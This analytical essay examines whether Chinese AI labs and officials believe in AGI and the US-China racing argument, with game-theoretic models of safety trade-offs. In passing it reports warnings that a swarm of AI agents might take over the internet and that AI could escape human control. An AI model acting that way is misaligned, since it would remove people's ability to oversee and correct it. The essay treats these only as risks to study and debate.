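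Some of the work predates the announcements. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, described a system that records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. It also claimed the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Qian, who reports both claims, notes that neither organisation used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or its Chinese equivalent.

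In March MiniMax (2026) released M2.7 and called it the company's first model to take a deep part in its own evolution. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, MiniMax's researchers said M2.7 could update its memory and build complex skills while it ran training experiments, and that this experience then fed back into its learning. These are the company's own claims. The 80 percent figure is weak evidence of how far AI has replaced researchers, because somebody still has to decide which code is worth writing.

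The clearest commitment came from Zhipu. In July Tang wrote to his staff about a "Touch High" plan that would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* quotes him as writing that "Anything short of the summit is failure." TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists his four priorities:

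- Long-horizon tasks, meaning large projects rather than instant answers.
- Autonomous agent systems.
- Fully self-training AI.
- What Tang called "extreme safety governance".

The safety work includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's answers by studying its internal workings. Mint (2026) reports that Tang gave the company two years for the project and promised billions of dollars for understanding how AI makes decisions.

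That would be a very large sum for Zhipu. In September the company raised $5 billion and said that about 60 percent of the net proceeds, roughly $3 billion, would go to its next GLM models and the self-training system, according to CNA. That would leave at most about $2 billion for everything else. Zhipu could count some safety research as model development, or pay for it with later income, but Tang's promise alone does not show that the company has spent the money.

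A few days after the fundraising announcement, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The paper divides AI self-improvement into five stages. In the first stage, an AI only carries out improvement procedures that human engineers have designed. It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself. Later it works out what new information or experience it needs, and it adapts to changes after its release. In the fifth stage, it keeps refining the methods that people or machines use to improve AI.

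The researchers count an improvement only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer does not qualify. They see a relatively clear path in software engineering and greater obstacles in robotics and scientific discovery, but they give no timetable. They also call for verified testing environments so that developers can check that an update is safe before deploying it.

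A company could do all of this work without believing in AGI because, as Qian points out, automating its programming saves money either way. The letter to Zhipu's staff is better evidence of belief in AGI, because Tang gave AGI as the reason for the work and accepted lower short-term returns.

### Why many Chinese researchers expect AGI to need a body

Qian finds that Chinese researchers also tend to imagine self-improving AI as learning from acting in the physical world. Researchers call this embodied AI, and it usually means robots. In the version popular at American labs, self-improvement happens entirely in software and can go as fast as the computers allow.

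She breaks the idea into three steps. A model learns to take in images and sound as well as text, and to predict how the world will respond to what it does. A robot then gives it a body, so that it can test those predictions. The results of its actions go back into training, and the improved model acts again. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that stored data alone can't complete this loop, because it contains only what humans have already expressed.

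Several prominent scientists hold some version of this view. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua expects AI to progress from talking with people to acting in virtual worlds, and then in the physical one. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, also puts physical interaction at the final stage. *China's Embodied AI*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, describes a nationwide move towards embodiment as a path to AGI and contrasts it with the West's focus on language models.

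If they are right, AGI will probably take longer. A program can run thousands of simulated attempts in the time a robot takes to pick up one cup, and robots also break. Qian expects the Chinese loop to take far longer to close than the one American executives describe.

Qian explains the difference partly by access to chips. If the first lab to automate AI research wins, a lab with few chips has little chance. If AGI depends on robots, factories and data from the physical world, China's manufacturing becomes an advantage, and the slower timetable gives the country time to improve its chips. Chinese labs therefore have an incentive to favour theories in which computing power isn't decisive. Qian thinks this incentive is only part of the explanation, and that scarcity, official support for practical uses of AI and sincere belief probably developed together. She applies the same reasoning to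 Americans, who have many chips and fewer factories.

There are also good technical reasons for the view. Even a lab with unlimited chips would have to wait for physical experiments. At AGI-Next, Lin described friends who use AI to search for new drugs. He said simulations are not enough because somebody still has to run the real experiments, and that work remains slow and largely manual.

The pattern also has large exceptions, which Qian acknowledges. Liang treats robots as a problem for AGI to solve, and Zhipu's main bet is on coding. Many of the strongest supporters of embodiment are professors or heads of state-backed institutes, who don't have to release a competitive language model every few months. Google DeepMind builds world models even though it has many chips. So the difference is mostly one of emphasis, and it is larger among Chinese scientists in general than among the heads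 of the frontier labs.

### AGI without superintelligence?

Observers disagree about how far Chinese labs expect AI to advance after AGI. One view is that the labs want human-level AI that does useful work, and don't expect recursive self-improvement to carry it far beyond human abilities. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, comes close to this view in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, where he describes the Chinese AI community as more concerned with practical applications than with AGI timelines or an intelligence explosion. Qian similarly writes that Chinese AI figures increasingly describe something like building a human from the ground up, rather than a superbrain made of code.

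An interview study seems to support them, but contains very little evidence about China. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They recruited seven through published papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal networks and recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks were.

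Twenty of the 25 participants in Field and colleagues' study named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. But the study counted only five companies as frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), so no participant was included as an employee of a Chinese frontier lab.

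Field and colleagues quote only one person on Chinese views, a professor at a university in China. He said that when he raised the intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, people thought it was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just wanted to use AI to make money. Field and colleagues call their international comparison speculative. Academics in their study were also more sceptical than people at the labs, so the scepticism the professor saw around him may reflect academia as much as China. He doesn't seem to have shared it, because he warned that self-improving AI would make researchers irrelevant.

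Chorzempa, by contrast, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. He said the firms see themselves as fast followers and expect to build on American work on the hard problems of alignment and security. A firm could take self-improvement very seriously and still say little about its consequences if it expects others to deal with them.

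In the DeepSeek transcript, Liang says he believes that AI can exceed human knowledge and accelerate its own development, two of the main premises behind superintelligence. But he also says that there may be a ceiling nobody can see yet, and he rejects the idea of a critical point. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour investor meeting. Such a meeting is an odd place to raise them, so this shows only that they were not part of his pitch.

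Some engineers at leading Chinese labs told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat from AI is a distant concern because the technology is still too immature. They might agree with their American counterparts about what a superintelligent system could do but think that nobody will build one soon.

"AGI but not superintelligence" therefore describes the wider Chinese research community better than it describes Liang or the researchers who mapped the five stages. It remains unclear whether most lab heads expect an intelligence explosion. Few people seem to have asked them what happens in the year after AI can do an AI researcher's job, and their answers would be the best evidence.

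### Where the belief in AGI came from

ChatGPT's success can't by itself explain why Chinese labs took up AGI, because two of them date their work to before its release. Tang says that his laboratory turned to large models in 2019. A MiniMax speaker at the Shanghai Forum said that the company began in early 2022 and that its founder had foreseen the shift to general-purpose models, though founders often remember their early plans as clearer than they were. American labs had already published large language models by 2019, so these dates don't show that the Chinese labs came to AGI independently.

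Chinese and Western labs discussed self-improvement within months of each other in 2026. MiniMax and Luo both spoke publicly about self-evolution in March, three months before Anthropic's report, so the report can't have started the trend. But Amodei had described the same process in January, and the idea is far older than any of the labs. Chow traces the term "intelligence explosion" to the British mathematician Jack Good, who coined it in 1965.

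*The Last AI Built by Humans* looks like an echo of Good's line that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans need ever make. Anyone might think of AI improving itself, but the phrase about the last invention is more distinctive, so it is a better clue to where the idea came from. It suggests that the source was Good, whom Western researchers also read, or a later Western author who repeated him. One of Liang's investors explicitly linked the Chinese and Western vocabularies when he described continual learning as what people abroad call recursive improvement.

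People working on AI in China could certainly encounter American debates about AGI. *Topology of "China AI"*, by the blogger afraw, describes an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies who reads X every morning and debates on LessWrong, an American forum where people have discussed superintelligence for years. Yao brought his views home from OpenAI. But both men may have sought out American debates because they were already interested in AGI.

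The belief that AGI needs a body has the best claim to Chinese roots. Zhang Bo pioneered embodied AI research in China in the 1980s, decades before American export controls, so the chip shortage can't have created the idea, though it may explain why the idea is popular now. But the labs with the fewest chips don't favour robots most, as we would expect if the shortage directly shaped their views. DeepSeek received fewer Huawei chips than the large internet companies and puts robots last, while ByteDance and Tencent, which are much richer, have invested more heavily in world models. Scarcity may influence the country's scientists and officials more than individual labs. Any effect it does have is partly a reaction to Washington's export controls.

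Liang's conduct suggests that he, at least, means what he says about AGI. He put up 40 percent of DeepSeek's 50 billion yuan funding round himself, about 20 billion yuan. He also told investors that DeepSeek had considered closing its consumer products because it put so little effort into them. A founder who used AGI only as a sales pitch would be more likely to spend investors' money than his own. Tang has changed his company's stated priorities but has had only a few months to act on them. The evidence for Yan and Yang is still mostly what they have said.

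Chinese and Western labs most likely share the goal of AGI because they got it from a common source and then had years of contact. The labs' own results probably matter more to their confidence in it now. Liang expects non-linear progress because AI already helps his staff build the next model, and he would still have that reason if American labs lost interest in AGI.

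## The racing argument, premise by premise

The racing argument's advice, to reach AGI before a rival does, is sound only if five things are true:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly.
3. A rival holding that advantage would be catastrophic.
4. The rival will go at full speed whatever we do.
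5. Going faster lowers the danger from the rival more than it raises the danger of an accident.

"We" can be any country or company. American versions usually have China as the rival, but a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list four assumptions that closely resemble the first four premises. They first grant all four and argue that racing would still be a mistake because it makes accidents and wars more likely. They then dispute two of them, the decisive advantage and the rival's determination to race.

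### Developers can build AGI soon

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over the last four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He sees similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. If progress continues at anything like that rate, AGI within a few years is a reasonable guess.

Programming may be a misleading guide, because a computer can often check whether a program works, and most jobs have no such test. Researchers have also given later dates than AI executives. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Some officials who talk about a race with China don't expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according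 to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the survey but notes that estimates of the time to AGI have fallen quickly in recent years, and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. A supporter of racing can also reply that if there is a one in five chance of AGI by 2030, and the first to build it will dominate the world, a government can't wait for certainty. That seems right to me as reasoning about risk, but anyone who accepts it should take a one in five chance of losing control just as seriously.

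### The first to build it gains a decisive advantage

A country with AGI could run many copies of it and set them to work on science, engineering and AI research itself. Faster research would produce a richer economy and better weapons. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if it keeps scaling and nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, the present American lead of six or seven months would equal five or six years of ordinary progress. Some analysts fear that AI could then find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every incoming missile, so that nuclear weapons would no longer deter attacks.

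Five or six years might not be enough to disarm a nuclear power, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Armies also need drones and missiles manufactured in large numbers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics drop out of the argument once one side has a slightly better model.

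Followers can also stop a leader from pulling away by distilling its models or stealing them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on an influential five-level security scale, where level five is enough to keep out the best-resourced state attackers. A government that saw itself falling hopelessly behind might even sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

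Supporters of the premise usually cite recursive self-improvement. If AI takes over AI research, a lead of a few months could become much larger before rivals have time to copy or steal the technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, and a country that doesn't control its AI has no advantage to use. The premise therefore looks plausible for a large lead but doubtful for a small one. If dominating a rival requires a lead of years, a country that reaches AGI six months late may have lost very little.

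### A rival with that advantage would be catastrophic

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described China as an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state and the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and censors, who can refuse orders. If AI did all their work, a dictatorship with no foreign rivals might never end.

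An American winner could abuse the same power. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence might help a dictator at home. Amodei also worries about this, and in the same essay he ranks AI companies, by implication including his own, as the next risk after authoritarian governments.

His answer, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises it, is that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. A supporter can add that the premise only requires democracies to be safer winners than autocracies. Elections and courts can fail, but a winner that has them is less likely to rule the world as a tyrant than one that doesn't. This is a good reply if the concern is for humanity as a whole. An argument from national self-interest doesn't need it, since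 any government would dread a rival that could dominate it, whatever the rival's political system.

Comparing a rival's victory with an accident that kills everyone is harder. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who think this way would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. People under a foreign dictatorship have at least some chance of outliving it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that extinction may be substantially worse than domination by an adversary.

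### The rival will go at full speed whatever we do

Chinese labs have commercial reasons to keep improving their models even if nobody in China believes the racing argument. A government also can't easily see what goes on inside another country's data centres, so it might stop and find out too late that its rival hadn't. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that declining to build the technology could mean that one "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

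But the premise also requires a rival whose speed doesn't depend on ours, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is unrealistic. They argue that when one country races, its opponent concludes that it must race too. They also doubted in 2025 that an AGI race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still saw none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They add that the US government has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a country in a race would be unlikely to do.

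A supporter of racing can reply that an open race might begin without warning, and that restraint is dangerous without a way to check on the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum largely accept this and propose agreements with inspections and penalties. Training a frontier model still takes a very large computer cluster, which is fairly easy to monitor, though better algorithms may eventually make such clusters unnecessary.

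They also consider mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in which each power would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first by covert means and cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missiles. This could slow everyone down for a while. But if data centres became too secure to hack, only the missiles would be left, and one side might fire them because it wrongly believed the other was training a forbidden model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM would be more or less likely than a race to end in nuclear war.

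### Speed lowers the total danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known defence of this premise in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a country with "a healthy lead" could use part of it when necessary, for example to spend extra months on alignment (making AI systems act as their makers intend), while a country level with its rival would not have that time. Another argument for speed is technical. Researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI when they have powerful AI to study, and such systems could do some of the research themselves.

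But speed also reduces the time for that research. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many safety methods only work if somebody can stop. A test showing that a model is dangerous is little use to a company that feels it has to release the model anyway. Alignment also wouldn't prevent every catastrophe, since a perfectly obedient AGI could still obey a tyrant or frighten a rival into a preventive war.

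Rendall and colleagues also question whether the leader would use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China doesn't attack before the United States finishes, and if Washington then treats safety as an important goal. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. The governments most convinced that a rival's victory would be catastrophic may also be the least willing to give up even a month of their lead for safety.

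The remaining reply is that if the rival is racing regardless, most of the accident risk already exists, and our haste adds only a little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race if it were certain its opponent would. So the case for speed depends heavily on the previous premise, that nothing we do will slow the rival.

### How the feared rival became China

The argument is older than the rivalry with China. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. This is already the racing argument, but the rival is an American company. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men helped found in December 2015.

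By 2017 Altman was pointing to a different rival, China. According to the New Yorker, which Transformer cites, he warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. It was well timed, because China's State Council had published a plan that year to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He was defending his company against regulation, and his argument didn't depend on AGI.

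In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that the United States was underprepared for Chinese competition. It called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. According to Transformer, which cites WIRED, the key work on them was done by several officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, and at the White House science office.

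One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which published a mathematical warning about AI races in 2013. The people who worried about AI catastrophes and those who made China policy thus sometimes overlapped, though this doesn't show that the warning influenced the controls.

Transformer says three ideas became popular in Washington policy circles after ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner combined them into one argument in 2024 and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and, according to Transformer, manages over $1.5 billion. Later in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme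 like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Amodei put more weight on slowing the rival than on speeding up. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described an "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies would advance quickly while limiting their adversaries' access to chips. He wrote that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", as quoted by ChinaTalk. Chip controls appeal to someone who fears both China and accidents because they can widen a lead without requiring the leader to cut corners on safety. Anthropic relied on the same advantage in its 2026 paper on US–China competition and called computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI.

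The Trump administration still talks about AI as a race, with Trump himself saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but it has often changed what counts as winning. David Sacks, while he was White House AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's." By that definition, selling American chips to China can make sense, though it would be reckless if AGI were near and decisive.

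Transformer argues that Silicon Valley sold Washington this story because it served the companies, though it grants that some advocates are probably sincere. The history shows that the argument was useful to people who wanted contracts, funding or lighter regulation. It says less about whether the argument is wrong, since a true warning can also be profitable. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded the Washington research centre and has close links with Anthropic.)

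### Amodei's position in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he warned a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down.

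Amodei still fears China. He writes in the same essay that if China took the lead in AI, it "would pose grave danger" to America and everyone else (KPBS). In the essay, he also asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

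In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes three stages in the proposal. First, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, a step Anthropic committed to. Labs in the United States and other democracies would then coordinate, followed eventually by some international coordination that includes China. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, Trump refused, and Beijing condemned the essay.

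Amodei therefore still accepts that AGI is near and that a Chinese victory would be terrible, but he no longer thinks more speed makes the world safer. He also seems to think China's speed could depend on what others do, since he wants its cooperation eventually. Bauschard sees a contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while treating an American lead as protection. I don't think it is one, because both dangers could be real, and a lead from chip controls could give the US time to slow down, much as Aschenbrenner hoped. However, the measures that protect the lead also give China a reason to distrust the invitation to slow down.

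### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the Oxford institute's warning, models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

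A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks it is if a rival wins. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting, because the teams' abilities usually differ by more than any team can gain by skipping precautions.

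Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has just made a disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

ε*se*/µ = ε/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

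With two teams, enmity *e* = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose total safety. With five teams and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity and spread of capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
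| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and two teams that know they are close have a reason to undercut each other on safety. Labs and governments follow each other's test scores closely, so the right-hand column is probably the most realistic.

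When the teams have full information, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is enmity. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to drop its own precautions and overtake. This gives a rough estimate of how much safety Aschenbrenner's healthy lead would allow. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity for every team, but this step uses only the second team's. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 if the second team has an enmity of 1, and 0.6 if it has an enmity of 0.5. If the model is roughly right, how cautious America can be with a given lead depends on how much China dreads an American victory.

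The model assumes a single finishing line and that safety always reduces speed. Someone who doubts that the first AGI brings a decisive advantage can represent this with a lower *e*, because coming second is then less bad.

### A two-player illustration

A simpler version with invented numbers shows what happens when the two sides differ. Each player chooses to be careful or fast. A careful winner succeeds with probability 0.9 and a fast one with probability 0.6. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one is fast, that player wins. As before, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e* and a disaster is worth 0.

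| My choice | My payoff if the rival is careful | My payoff if the rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0.9(1 − *e*/2) | 0.6(1 − *e*) |
| Fast | 0.6 | 0.6(1 − *e*/2) |

If the rival is fast, I do better by being fast too whenever *e* is above zero. If the rival is careful, I do better by being careful as long as 0.9(1 − *e*/2) is greater than 0.6, which is true when *e* is below 2/3.

Above 2/3, speed is always the better choice, so both players go fast and end up worse off than if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 2/3, there are two stable outcomes, one where both players are careful and one where both are fast, because neither player gains by switching alone. This is a stag hunt, in which each player will cooperate only if the other does.

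The threshold depends on how dangerous speed is. If a fast winner succeeded with probability 0.8, speed would always be the better choice once enmity exceeded only 0.22. If that probability were below 0.45, half a careful winner's, it would be stable for both players to be careful even if they thought a rival's victory was as bad as a disaster. So two people with the same view of China can disagree about racing because they estimate the accident risk differently.

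Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same move from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Their payoff numbers only rank the outcomes. They start with numbers that a supporter of racing might accept, then change them as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of their argument | Neither races | I race alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The supporter's view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
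| They add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| They doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| They add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Most of their case depends on the last step. In the third row, racing is better than holding back if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back, so a cautious government would probably race. Only the benefits of cooperation and deterrence make restraint clearly better when the rival holds back too. On the other hand, they never reduce the lone racer's payoff for accidents, which favors racing alone, even though a lone fast player causes a disaster 40 percent of the time in the two-player illustration.

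Now suppose that one player has *e* = 1 and the other has *e* = 0.3. If its rival is careful, the fearful player gets 0.45 from being careful and 0.6 from being fast. If its rival is fast, it gets 0 from being careful and 0.3 from being fast, so it goes fast either way. The calmer player would be careful if its rival were (0.765 against 0.6), but because its rival is fast, it goes fast too (0.51 against 0.42). Both end up racing, although only one of them believes that losing would be a disaster. The chance of an accident rises from 10 percent to 40 percent, and even the fearful player gets less than if both had been careful (0.3 instead of 0.45).

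A race can also start when neither player is that fearful, if one of them misjudges the other. A player with *e* = 0.3 should stay careful unless it thinks its rival is more than about 65 percent likely to go fast. At *e* = 0.6, that threshold drops to about 14 percent.

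## Whether the racing argument is held in China

In the two-player illustration, one fearful player was enough to start a race. Several American lab heads and officials have said how much they fear a Chinese victory, but it is harder to tell what the Chinese side fears. Chinese lab leaders talk about AGI and Chinese officials talk about rivalry, but they rarely combine the two, as the racing argument requires.

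### How near AGI is

The heads of most leading Chinese labs expect AGI, though few give a date. In an autumn 2025 speech quoted in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), Alibaba's Wu Yongming said the industry now regards AGI as a certainty, and that AI will go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself. In July 2026 Yan Junjie of MiniMax announced in a letter that he would take no salary until AGI arrives, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *巨浪已来* (可, 2026). The salary can't matter much to him, since in the same letter he promised staff and open-source developers 5 percent of the company's shares, then worth about $540 million.

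Robin Li, who heads the search company Baidu, is less confident. He has said that "today's most powerful AI is far from AGI". ChinaTalk quoted the remark in early 2025, in an imagined debate between a believer and a sceptic on whether China is racing to AGI.

Government documents give little sign that officials expect AGI soon. According to Chan, the 2017 national AI plan mentions AGI once, in passing, and AI Plus (AI+), the main programme for putting AI to use across the economy, does not mention it at all. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan has a line about exploring development paths for general AI, but Transformer considers the wording too cautious to commit the country to any particular approach.

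In 2023 the Party's Politburo did call for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A few months later the Party newspaper People's Daily explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI. Chan and ChinaTalk's sceptic both conclude that Beijing meant general-purpose AI. The article is less clear, because in Chan's own translation general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalise as humans do, which is close to what Western labs mean by AGI. But the article also said the technology was in its early stages, so the leadership probably didn't expect it soon, whichever meaning it intended.

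### Whether the first to reach it wins

Some American labs have made strong claims about the advantage of being first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a document for investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

Chan finds nearly the opposite view in China, where people seem to think that if the United States reaches AGI first, China can quickly catch up and perhaps overtake it. At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that Chinese teams in electric cars and manufacturing had copied a proven method and then improved on it. Yang Qiang, who also spoke there, noted that the internet began in America but that China later built WeChat. According to ChinaTalk, Yao also said that once someone has proved that something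 can work in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, Chinese teams are confident of working it out within months.

These examples wouldn't persuade someone who expects recursive self-improvement. An electric car doesn't design the next electric car, so the first company to make one couldn't use it to pull steadily further ahead.

Zhipu's Tang Jie comes closest to the racing argument's premise. In his July 2026 letter to staff, he wrote that whoever first raises the upper limit of intelligence by an inch can redefine what every industry can do, according to 可. In the text of the letter in 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), he introduces this upper limit as the place to find the real commercial opportunities. His claim is about markets, where a company can profit greatly from being first without gaining power over others.

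The letter also contains a calculation that Tang took from a Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI*, according to OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*. If the number of running copies of an AGI grew tenfold every year, there would be 100 million after five years (which implies about 1,000 at the start). Together they would amount to a superintelligence, even if no single copy became smarter than a person. An American strategist might then ask what that many copies could do in weapons design, but Tang goes on to discuss operating systems, chip design, finance and law.

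Officials treat AI as extremely important, but that doesn't mean they think second place is hopeless. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and Chan remarks that nobody "won" the internet. Other official language is more competitive. Wen Gao, the lab director who advises the government, wrote in February 2025 that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". In a September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for strategic rivalry (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). Chen also said that the war between the United States and Iran had shown how better AI helps on the battlefield, but neither he nor Wen Gao claimed that the leader's advantage would be permanent.

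### What an American victory would mean

To hold the racing argument, a Chinese lab head would have to believe that an American lab reaching AGI first would be a catastrophe. In the remarks that Chan, ChinaTalk and the news reports quote, Liang, Tang, Yan, Wu, Yao and their colleagues never say this. They often mention the American lead, but describe it as a shortage of chips, money or boldness that China has to overcome.

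A Chinese lab leader may still have made the racing argument. Most Chinese interviews never appear in English, and only a systematic search of them could show that no lab leader has made it. Founders who use American chips or have American customers also have reasons not to voice a fear of American AGI. But warning about American AGI would be politically safe in Beijing and might help win state money, as warnings about China have done in Washington. Silence about American AGI is therefore somewhat better evidence of a lack of concern than silence about loss of control, which is more awkward to discuss.

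Chinese officials do say that American AI threatens them. Chen warned that the leading AI powers could cite national security to restrict access to technology, monopolize industry standards and keep their ecosystems closed, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He put more emphasis on "hostile forces" using deepfakes and social media bots to stir up division and threaten the political system. For a Party determined to stay in power, that may be the nearest thing to a catastrophe. But deepfakes and bots already exist, and they would be just as threatening if nobody ever built AGI.

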